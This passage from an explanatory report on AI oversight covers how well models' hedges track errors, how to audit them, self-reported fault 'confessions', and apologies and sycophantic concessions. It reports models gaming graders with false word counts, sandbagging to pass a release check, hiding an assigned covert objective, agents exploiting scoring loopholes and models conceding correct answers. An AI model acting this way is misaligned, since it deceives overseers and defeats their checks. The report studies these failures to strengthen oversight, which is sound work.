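The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 at 50%. People's baseline trust, *b*, began at about 0.6, so they treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, and they treated the same 50% as a chance of about 13%. Their *w* had also risen, so they responded more strongly to differences in confidence. In the model, each surprise changes both *b* and *w*, and people adjusted *b* most when an overconfident AI turned out to be wrong.

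Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. The group's average *w* ended near zero, which suggests that participants had generally stopped using the AI's confidence, even though it would have been an excellent guide if they had read it in reverse. This resembles the cry wolf effect, except that the signal here was actively misleading.

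These results are encouraging for systems that are consistently too sure or too modest, but conditions were unusually good for learning. Participants got instant feedback, while most overseers get it late or not at all. The experiment also took about nine minutes, and participants had no independent way to check the AI.

Someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. With experience, people can correct for confidence that is consistently too high, but not for confidence that is the same for right and wrong answers, as in the puzzle task. Users of such a system can at best learn to disregard its hedges.

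### Less effort on confident answers

Confident answers may also get less scrutiny because people save their effort for the doubtful ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that a statement was true, and could search the web. Participants spent about 40% less time on statements that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

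A second experiment, with 2,000 people, compared several ways of using the estimates. When people saw the AI's estimate for every statement, they used outside sources less and spent less time than when they saw none, and three measures of effort were 9% to 11% lower. But their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. The estimates improved accuracy more than the reduced checking lowered it, which suggests that less checking is not always a loss.

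These estimates were better than the hedges in the puzzle task because the researchers had calibrated them beforehand against statements whose truth they knew. It therefore makes sense to spend less time on statements rated 90% likely to be true, though the one in ten that is false will also get less attention. People would have done better to follow the AI whenever its estimate was above 69% or below 33%. They were more accurate than the AI only when its estimate fell between those values. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

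The researchers therefore tried letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and giving people only the doubtful ones. Accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's estimates for those statements and 74.7% when they didn't. The AI's doubt was useful for choosing which statements a person should check, but showing it to the person barely improved accuracy.

Letting the AI decide alone is reasonable for trivia but harder to defend for diagnoses, where one confident error can do serious harm. It also removes the person who might have caught that error. The case for dividing the work between people and AI may weaken as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a frontier model from mid-2026, the best division would give people far fewer statements to judge and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI judge them all.

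### How well models' hedges match their errors

Models usually place their hedges better than chance would, but often only slightly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also replayed moves from the full set of puzzle games with three models, and calculated what would happen if each model hedged the half of its moves it was least sure of. These are the results when the models saw the pieces as images.

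| Model | AUC | Errors hedged (recall) | Right moves hedged | Hedged moves that were wrong (precision) | All moves that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 57% | 46% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 0.60 | 57% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 68% | 41% | 45% | 33% |

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the best of the three, but it would still have hedged 41% of its right moves. Suppose a system with the same recall and false-hedge rate gave 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and people responded to its hedges as they did in the puzzle experiment. They would accept about one fewer error and reject about 12 more right answers. This estimate is rough because people's responses to hedges are uncertain and may differ when errors are rare. But it shows that a system can far exceed the 27% minimum for recall and still do more harm than good.

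The models' uncertainty reflected some kinds of error less than others. It rose clearly when the researchers made the instructions vaguer. When they added pieces that looked like the intended one, errors rose sharply but uncertainty barely changed. The model often gave most of its probability to one wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. Hedges are least likely to reveal errors like these. A system that confuses two patients with similar names might likewise assign a high probability to the wrong record.

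The models also rarely asked what the Helper meant. When given images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on moves that the recorded AI had got wrong (22% compared with 11%), but the difference nearly disappeared when the models read descriptions of the pieces instead.

Hedges in ordinary answers vary just as much. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used a small program, trained on people's ratings of hedging phrases, to convert the wording of models' answers into confidence scores. They then measured how well these scores separated right answers from wrong ones on three sets of factual questions. The figures below are AUCs for GPT-5 mini.

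| Source of the confidence score | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an ordinary answer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| A number the model gives on request | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

On two of the three sets, the model's unprompted hedges were barely better than chance at marking its errors. Telling it to hedge when unsure helped on all three, and asking it to state its confidence as a number helped considerably more on the two sets where verbal hedges did worst. The model had useful information about its likely errors that its ordinary sentences did not convey, much as Steyvers and colleagues found with earlier models.

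The same phrase can also signal different levels of confidence in different tasks. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the first. They then calculated the model's average confidence when it used each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely", and tested how well averages from one set of questions predicted its confidence in new answers. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1 when the new questions came from the same set, and by 0.26 when they came from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12.

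Most phrases also covered a narrow range of confidence, and for many models the order of the phrases became much less stable when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. A reader can probably learn more from whether such a model hedges than from which phrase it uses. The study did not measure how often hedged answers were wrong. A model that repeats the same false claim every time counts as confident, so its hedges could match its confidence perfectly and still fail to mark the error.

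Putting confidence into words can introduce errors even when the number is known. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They mostly chose the same phrase when given the same prediction again, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models the exact summary figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, did not solve the problem.

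A designer can avoid this last source of error by using ordinary software, instead of the model, to word the doubts. For example, a program could add "I'm not sure" whenever a tested score falls below a fixed threshold.

### Auditing hedges before people see them

An organisation can find out how accurate a system's hedges are before showing them to anyone. It needs a sample of the system's real work and experts who can establish which parts are wrong.

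1. Collect outputs from the job the system will do, in their natural proportions, and divide them into claims that the system can hedge separately. Record which claims it hedges and any confidence score behind the hedges.
2. Have experts mark each claim right or wrong against the source without seeing the hedges, which might influence them.
3. Calculate recall, precision and the false-hedge rate. Compare precision with the overall error rate, which is the precision that random hedges would have.
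4. Repeat the calculation for each important kind of claim, such as doses and diagnoses, and for cases that are easy to confuse, such as similar drug names.
5. If the hedges come from a score, use half the sample to correct the score and choose a threshold, then test both on the other half.
6. Show the hedges to a small group of overseers and compare them with a group who see no hedges and a group who see the same number placed at random.

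For the correction in the fifth step, Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true. With a smaller sample, ten bands or fewer would be safer. The correction improves calibration, but if the raw scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, it does little to help. In that case, the organisation should look for a different signal, such as disagreement among repeated answers or a mismatch with the source document.

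The group with random hedges shows whether it matters which answers are hedged. If overseers do as well with random hedges as with the system's own, the system's hedges are working as a general reminder to be careful, and a plain sentence might work as well. If they do worse than people who see no hedges, the organisation should leave the hedges out. It should record people's responses to all four combinations of right or wrong and hedged or unhedged, since an overall acceptance rate would hide both false assurance and false alarms.

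Recall needs the largest sample because its estimate depends on the number of errors found. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors, assuming they are independent. If 5% of claims are wrong, the experts have to check about 1,900 claims. They can save work by checking all the hedged claims and a random sample of the unhedged ones, then scaling up the number of errors in that sample. Checking only the hedged claims would be enough to calculate precision but not recall, because it would leave out the errors that the system didn't hedge.

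No single threshold suits every job, because the harm from a missed error and the time needed to redo a right answer vary. The rough estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 12 needless rejections for each error avoided. That might be acceptable for drug doses if a second look takes a minute, but it would be absurd for the wording of routine letters.

If the hedges are good enough to use, overseers should also learn the error rate of the unhedged answers. For the invented summaries, the notice could read: "About 15 in 100 of the summaries I mark are wrong, and so are 2 or 3 in 100 of those I don't mark." Like any stated error rate, these figures need regular rechecking.

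## AI systems that report specific faults in their own work

An AI system that reports a specific fault in its work tells an overseer what is wrong and where to find it, whereas a hedge only gives them a reason to doubt the answer. In a study described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web, to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. If the agent had reported "I could not find the youth price, so I estimated it", all six would have known to check that price on the ticket page.

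An AI system's report of a specific fault in its own work helps only if it is true and the person who reads it then oversees the work better. AI developers have mostly studied whether such reports are true.

### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken a shortcut. The company tried this method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

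1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message then asks it for a *confession*, a separate report on that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and adds any uncertainties or close calls.
4. A second model scores the confession for honesty alone, by how complete and accurate it is. The score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

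A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model marked the word-count instruction as not followed.

The scoring model can be fooled too, so a model might learn to lie in its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easier way to score well. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. But a model that used the trick can show how the trick worked when it confesses. If the scorer accepts that admission more than half the time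 but a denial only half the time, training will favour the admission.

An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports the argument. The grader scored answers and confessions on word-count tasks like the letter. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the grader more often, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures. However, miscounted words are easy to admit and verify, which may not be true of a subtle flaw in a legal argument.

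### What the 4.4% figure counts

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4%. This is the share of all runs in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess it. The share of broken instructions that went unconfessed can be far higher. A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs and never confesses would score 5%, and so would one that misbehaves in half its runs and confesses in nine out of ten of those.

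*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article on the research, gives a fuller breakdown of outcomes on five tests of hallucination (inventing facts), though its four figures add up to only about 95%.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

On these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, and about 78% of its confessions were true. An overseer who checked every confession would find no hallucination in roughly one check in five. The lack of a confession was also informative, since about 6% of answers without a confession contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of all answers.

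The model's confession rate varied between evaluations. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations, but less than half the time in the twelfth, which the article does not name. In some tests of cheating, it reported nearly 90% of violations. An organisation that wants to rely on confessions needs to know the rate for the kind of fault it fears most, not just the average.

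Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed a particular instruction, and less likely to discuss the behaviour while saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. The newer confessions are more useful to a reader, but they may be more thorough rather than more honest.

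Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because a high score would prevent its release. Most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to keep its score low enough for release. Someone reading such a confession could correct the answers without learning the most important fact, that the model had been hiding its ability.

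### Training on small mistakes and testing on hidden objectives

A model has little reason to hide a small error such as a miscounted sentence. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested whether training a model to admit small errors also makes it more honest when it is under orders to conceal something. The method, *self-report fine-tuning*, used 385 school-level questions. Each appeared twice in the training data, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The 770 examples contained nothing about secret aims.

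The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. As a travel agent, for example, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even when they cost far more, and as a tutor it had to get a student's email address. Afterwards, the researchers questioned the model about its aims.

They scored its admissions with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of admissions that were true) and recall (the share of hidden objectives admitted):

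F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 when a model admits every hidden objective and makes no false admissions, and 0 when it admits nothing. The untrained model scored 0 because it denied its hidden objective every time. The trained model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted an objective in at most 1% of cases. When asked for specifics, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. When also given an innocent cover story, the trained model revealed as much as before on three of the four tasks.

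The result is striking, but overseers should interpret it cautiously. The hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. An objective acquired in training might be harder to put into words. Training also made the model less likely to follow its operator's instructions when they conflicted with a user's (61% of the time, down from 72%). The order to keep quiet came from the operator, so some of the new candour may be disobedience, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

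The admissions also described what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Depending on the task, the model achieved the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, and training did not significantly change this rate. An overseer who reads "my aim was to obtain the email address" still has to check the transcript to see whether the student gave the address.

### Whether people who read a list of faults find more errors

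Neither OpenAI nor Li and colleagues had people use the reports to review work, so their results cannot show whether the reports would help overseers catch more errors. Older research on AI critiques gives some reason to think they would.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models both to write summaries and to criticise them. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. People with critiques also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

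Assisted reviewers took most of the flaws they submitted straight from the model, about as many as unassisted reviewers found in total. For every ten flaws an unassisted reviewer found, an assisted one submitted about 15, with ten from the model and only five found by the reviewer. The reviewer would probably have found some of the model's ten anyway, but the total could rise even if people searched less for themselves.

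Later work tested separate models trained as critics of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but they also invented bugs that could mislead a reviewer. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and threw out some of the imaginary ones.

Reviewers seem to be worse at adding missing faults. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a ChatGPT review, and 24 starting from a list of every planted problem, which they believed an AI had written.

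| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems listed at the start | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems the reviewer added (average) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines of code discussed by the group | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's review listed 42% of the planted problems, but developers who began with it finished with no more of them than developers who began without a review. If they kept every problem on the list, they found only about one in seven of the rest. This figure is rough because it compares an average with a median, and ChatGPT may have missed the hardest problems. The experiment was also too small to rule out that the review halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem. But the developers' comments clustered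 on the lines that ChatGPT had picked out, which suggests that the list directed their search. The additional findings from ChatGPT's review were mostly minor.

People kept nearly everything on the complete list, but it saved them no time because they still had to understand each problem and check it in the code.

An outside reviewer wrote these lists, or appeared to. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something closer to an agent's own account of its work. In their final experiment, 12 people judged whether the agent Magentic-UI had completed tasks correctly. For half the tasks, they saw only the agent's ordinary record of its steps. For the rest, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements, each marked as met, contradicted or unknown, and a list of the agent's assumptions. The layout resembles that of OpenAI's confessions, although the researchers wrote the entries by hand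 from the agent's reasoning.

People judged 73% of outputs correctly without the checklist and 77% with it, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages show that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs in both cases, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right outputs that people rejected without the checklist.

When people missed an error, the checklist raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. They also spent less time on the errors they caught (230 seconds instead of 271), but with so few people that difference could be due to chance. An experiment this small could easily miss a real improvement in detection. It is still a reason for caution, because the researchers copied the agent's mistakes into the checklist, so the reviewer saw a green tick wherever the agent had wrongly counted a requirement as met.

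### Errors the system does not know about

A system cannot confess a fault it does not recognise. According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Li and colleagues found something similar in training, using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they taught the model to say, correctly, that those answers were false, its later honesty about hidden objectives mostly disappeared. When they taught it to report what it appeared to believe, much of that honesty returned. This kind of training gets a model to report what it believes about its work, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

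If Annie had written a confession about the healthy patient's summary, the confession might have marked "Record all diagnoses in the letter" as done, which would have given the reviewer another reason not to open the letter.

A model's report on its own work can miss faults. In a confession, the model goes through its instructions one at a time, and Barak and colleagues note that it may answer honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. A model may also leave relevant knowledge out of its critiques, as Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggested even their larger models did. Fault reports can therefore supplement checks that don't depend on the model, such as running the code or comparing a dose with the original letter, but can't replace them.

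### Serious faults buried in long reports

A report that covers every instruction can be long, and most of its entries will be unimportant. If a report lists 20 entries in no particular order, only one of them describes a serious fault, and the reviewer has time to read five, the reviewer has a one in four chance of seeing that fault.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) finds that AI code reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 45% said that the code's author ignored AI comments that often.

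An accurate report of a fault helps human oversight only if someone reads it. *Infinity Machine* (2026) recounts four incidents in which research agents exploited loopholes in how their work was scored. In two of them, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or messages, in one case under the heading "review risk", before the person in charge discovered it from the scores. A short alert at the top of the result might have reached that person sooner.

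### Reviewers who check only what the report lists

When an AI system lists faults in its work, reviewers can wrongly assume that the rest is sound, just as they can when a claim has no hedge. A list may mislead them more, because working through every entry can feel like a full review.

Whether a report helps overall depends on how many errors it leaves out:

share of errors caught = recall × share caught when listed + (1 − recall) × share caught when not listed

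Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors without a report, but with one they catch 95% of the errors it lists and only 20% of the others. The report helps if it lists more than 40% of the errors. If it lists 93%, the recall in OpenAI's hallucination tests, reviewers would catch about 90% of all errors. If it lists 30%, they would catch about 43%, fewer than with no report. The calculation should cover serious errors separately.

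One remedy is to keep reviewing some of the work that the system did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food assistance in the United States. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining those reviews with ordinary ones. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary reviews still helped because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. The simulation uses assumed rates, so the finding that combined reviews work better is more reliable than the counts.

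Tufano and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to show the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. The reviewer first searches unguided, then can use the AI's list of faults to find what they missed. This takes longer, and reviewers may search less carefully if they know a list is coming, so it makes most sense when a missed error would do serious harm.

### A format for fault reports

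A useful entry has four parts: the fault, its location, its consequence and a suggested check. The examples below are invented, except the estimated ticket price.

| Part | Web research | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | "I did not find the youth ticket price and used an estimate." | "I did not run the refund test you asked for, because the test server was down." |
| Location | "Line 3 of the cost table." | "The refund function in the payments file." |
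| Consequence | "The saving may be wrong, and the annual pass may not be cheaper." | "Customers could receive a refund twice." |
| Suggested check | "Look up the youth price on the aquarium's ticket page." | "Run the refund test. It should show one payment." |

Knowing the consequence of a fault helps a reviewer decide what to check first, but a list of broken instructions usually omits it. The report should list faults in order of possible harm, with perhaps three shown first and the rest one click away. People or ordinary software should set the rules for what counts as serious, because a model that misunderstands a fault may also misjudge the damage.

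The suggested check should lead to evidence outside the model. Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers did no better with a model's general research suggestions than without them, so "verify the price" is not enough. Evidence may also be safer than a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people checking facts. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found, along with its search results, raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on items the AI would have judged correctly. On items it would have judged wrongly, accuracy was 64% with the evidence and 62% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm. An entry can likewise quote the sentence that raised the problem and link to its source.

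Below the faults, the report should list what the system did not examine, such as pages that failed to load or tests it did not run. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. "No information found" and "requirement met" need separate labels, and neither should count towards an overall tick. The report should also give the measured share of errors that earlier reports left out, such as "In last month's audit, reports like this omitted 3 of 10 serious errors."

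### Testing with faults that the report omits

Almost any report would look good in a test where it lists every planted fault, as the complete list in Tufano and colleagues' experiment shows. Such a test excludes the faults that matter most, which are the ones a report omits.

Researchers could plant eight faults in each reviewer's material, some serious and some minor, and list four of them in the AI's fault report. Each fault should be listed for half the reviewers and left out for the other half, so that any difference in how reviewers handle listed and unlisted faults isn't due to the faults' difficulty. The report should also contain one false entry, to test whether reviewers change something that was right. One group would have the report from the start, another would receive it after a first review, and a third would never see it.

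The main result is the share of omitted faults that each group catches. Suppose people catch 50% of them without a report, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The earlier sample-size formula gives about 90 independent judgments per group. If each person reviews work with four omitted faults, and the correlation between one person's judgments is again 0.2, each group needs about 36 people.

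Researchers should also record whether reviewers fixed the errors they found. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and with 10% of the sound ratings. They often recognised a bad AI rating but still left their own rating unchanged.

If reviewers who see an AI system's report of its own faults catch more of the faults it lists but fewer of those it omits, whether to use the report depends on its recall, meaning the share of actual faults that it lists. An organisation can estimate recall with the same kind of expert audit used for hedges, then put the estimate into the formula for the share of errors caught. If recall for serious faults is too low, reviewers should see the report only after they have finished a first search.

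## Apologising, conceding and defending after an error is noticed

Once an overseer has noticed an error and objected to it, the system can apologise, agree or defend its answer. An unprompted fault report can help the overseer notice an error, but this reply can affect only what the overseer does next. Researchers have mostly asked which replies win back people's trust, and a reply can restore trust even when the system doesn't deserve it.

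### How far people follow an AI after it apologises

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two experiments published in the journal *AI & Society*. Participants looked at images and either estimated a weight, which has a right answer, or rated attractiveness, which does not. An AI or a human expert advised them. The adviser gave accurate estimates, then made a large error and either did nothing, apologised, or apologised and gave a cause. The AI blamed either itself, saying that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image, or something else, saying that the information people had fed into it did not include similar images.

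The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The result is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. A person who first guesses 70 kg, hears 90 kg from the adviser and settles on 80 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

After the error and the apology, the weight given to the advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. In the example, the person's final estimate would drop from 80 kg to 71 kg with the AI's advice and to about 73 kg with the expert's. Reliance fell further on the weight-estimation task than on the attractiveness task, perhaps because people expect a machine to be good at measuring things.

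A plain apology from the AI did not significantly restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. Giving a cause for the error restored some reliance when people were estimating weights, but not when they were scoring attractiveness. Blaming the data worked better than blaming the tool.

An overseer learns nearly the same thing from both explanations, that the AI does badly on some kinds of image. The difference in reliance therefore probably comes more from who gets the blame than from what people learned about the AI. Alternatively, the data explanation may have made ordinary images seem safe, which would be a better reason to follow the AI again.

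The researchers recommend that AI systems without human features blame outside causes in tasks with a right answer. They allow that a deceitful apology, which blames an outside cause for an internal fault, might be permissible in some settings, such as a navigation aid that has to keep its user calm. This is bad advice for oversight, because someone given a false cause will look for the fault in the wrong place.

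It is also unclear whether shifting the blame works in general. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants thought AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. That study was small and measured opinions, while the weight task measured how people used advice.

Trust and continued use can diverge after an error. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people used a conversational AI that failed and then tried to make amends. Human-like replies and explanations of the failure restored trust about equally, but people who got explanations were more likely to keep using the system. People's preferences are an even weaker guide to which responses help oversight. The 162 people in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake, but had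 no clear preference when the chatbot had invented something, the kind of error overseers most need help with.

### Trust repair between people and robots

Researchers have studied robots' apologies for longer and found modest effects. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations restored trust best, but the overall benefit over saying nothing was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

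Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these replies fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that, over repeated mistakes, apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well and denials consistently did worst. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust dropped more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used a simpler reply.

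The reason a robot gives for an error also affects how well trust recovers. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led people into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and knowingly taken the fastest route. Explaining that it had missed the threat restored every aspect of trust measured, while explaining that it had chosen the route restored people's belief in its ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier navigation experiment, where blaming external factors repaired trust best and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it least.

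People had good reason to react this way, since a partner that knowingly accepts a risk to them will probably do so again. But their reaction means a developer who trains a system to win back trust may teach it to describe its choices as accidents. An overseer needs to know whether an error was a choice or an accident. If a coding agent skipped a test because the server was down, someone can restart the server, but if it skipped the test to finish sooner, it may have skipped others.

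### When restored trust is deserved

Suppose a system gets 20% of its answers wrong, both before and after it apologises. After catching an error, an overseer checks the sources for 80 of the next 100 answers. If errors are spread evenly and checking the source always reveals them, the overseer catches 16 of the 20 errors and misses four. The system then apologises so convincingly that the overseer checks only 30 of the following 100 answers and misses 14 errors. The number of missed errors has more than tripled, even though the apology succeeded by the usual measure.

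Less checking could be safe if the developer had repaired the fault. The share of answers that are wrong and get through is

error rate × share of answers not checked

If an overseer goes from checking 80 of every 100 answers to checking 30, the error rate would have to fall from 20% to below 6% for them to miss as few errors as before. An apology with a minor fix may therefore leave people less protected than when they were suspicious.

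A system can also deserve trust while its fault remains, if the overseer has learned where the errors occur. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are in the 25 answers that the system based on handwritten letters. An overseer who knows this can check those 25 and catch 15 errors, whereas checking 25 answers at random would catch about five. The overseer can reasonably trust the other 75 answers more than before, because their error rate is about 7%.

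Restoring trust may be justified even when the system hasn't changed, because people may have lost too much of it. One mistake is weak evidence about a system that has usually been right. A simple way to estimate reliability is to add one to the number of right answers, add two to the total number of answers, and divide the first by the second. After nine right answers in a row, the estimate is 10/11, or 91%. If the tenth answer is wrong, it falls to 10/12, or 83%. Someone who then ignores the system's advice altogether has overreacted. Robert worries that workers who lose trust in a robot may work around it and do their own jobs worse, even if the robot has improved.

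However, an apology is a poor remedy for that overreaction, since it works just as well for an unreliable system. A measured error rate is a better remedy. If the overseer already knows that the system is wrong 20% of the time, they should expect more errors, and neither another error nor an apology is a reason to change how much they check. The error may still reveal a new kind of fault, in which case they should look for the same fault elsewhere.

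A human colleague's apology can be more informative than a chatbot's, because it may commit the colleague to behaving differently. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots cannot make what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. It compares their apologies to a bank's recorded message apologising for keeping callers on hold. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation usually doesn't change the underlying model, so the system has no means of keeping a promise such as "I'll be more careful in future".

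### Conceding errors the system did not make

When a user objects to a correct answer, an AI system may apologise and change it. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose a nurse misreads a scanned letter and tells an AI system that the dose in its summary should be 5 mg, not 50 mg. If the system agrees, the record will be wrong, and the nurse will believe that two independent readings support it.

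A concession is informative only if the model concedes more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The following table compares three invented models that are each wrong 20% of the time. In each case, a tester objects to every answer in the same words, so the objection gives no clue about whether the answer is wrong.

| Model | Concedes when wrong | Concedes when right | Chance it was wrong, after a concession | Chance it was wrong, after a defence |
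|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Stubborn | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Discerning | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

For the yielding model, the fourth column comes from dividing its justified concessions by all its concessions:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%

The yielding model admits nearly all its errors, so it would look honest in a test that used only wrong answers. But when it says "You're right, I made a mistake", there is a 72% chance that its original answer was correct. The stubborn model's defence of an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is correct, because it lowers the chance of an error only from 20% to 16%.

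An organisation can measure these rates before it relies on a system's concessions. It needs about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones to estimate each rate to within 10 percentage points. Testers should raise the same objections to both sets, such as a neutral "Are you sure?", a flat "That's wrong" and a claim to be an expert. They should record whether the answer changed and whether the new one was right, because a model can apologise but keep its answer, or concede but replace one error with another.

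Overseers can also avoid inviting a false concession by asking questions that don't suggest an answer. If the nurse asks, "Isn't the dose 5 mg?", the wording indicates which answer would please. The nurse can instead ask the model to quote the line in the letter that gives the dose, then compare the quotation with the scan.

### Defending a wrong answer

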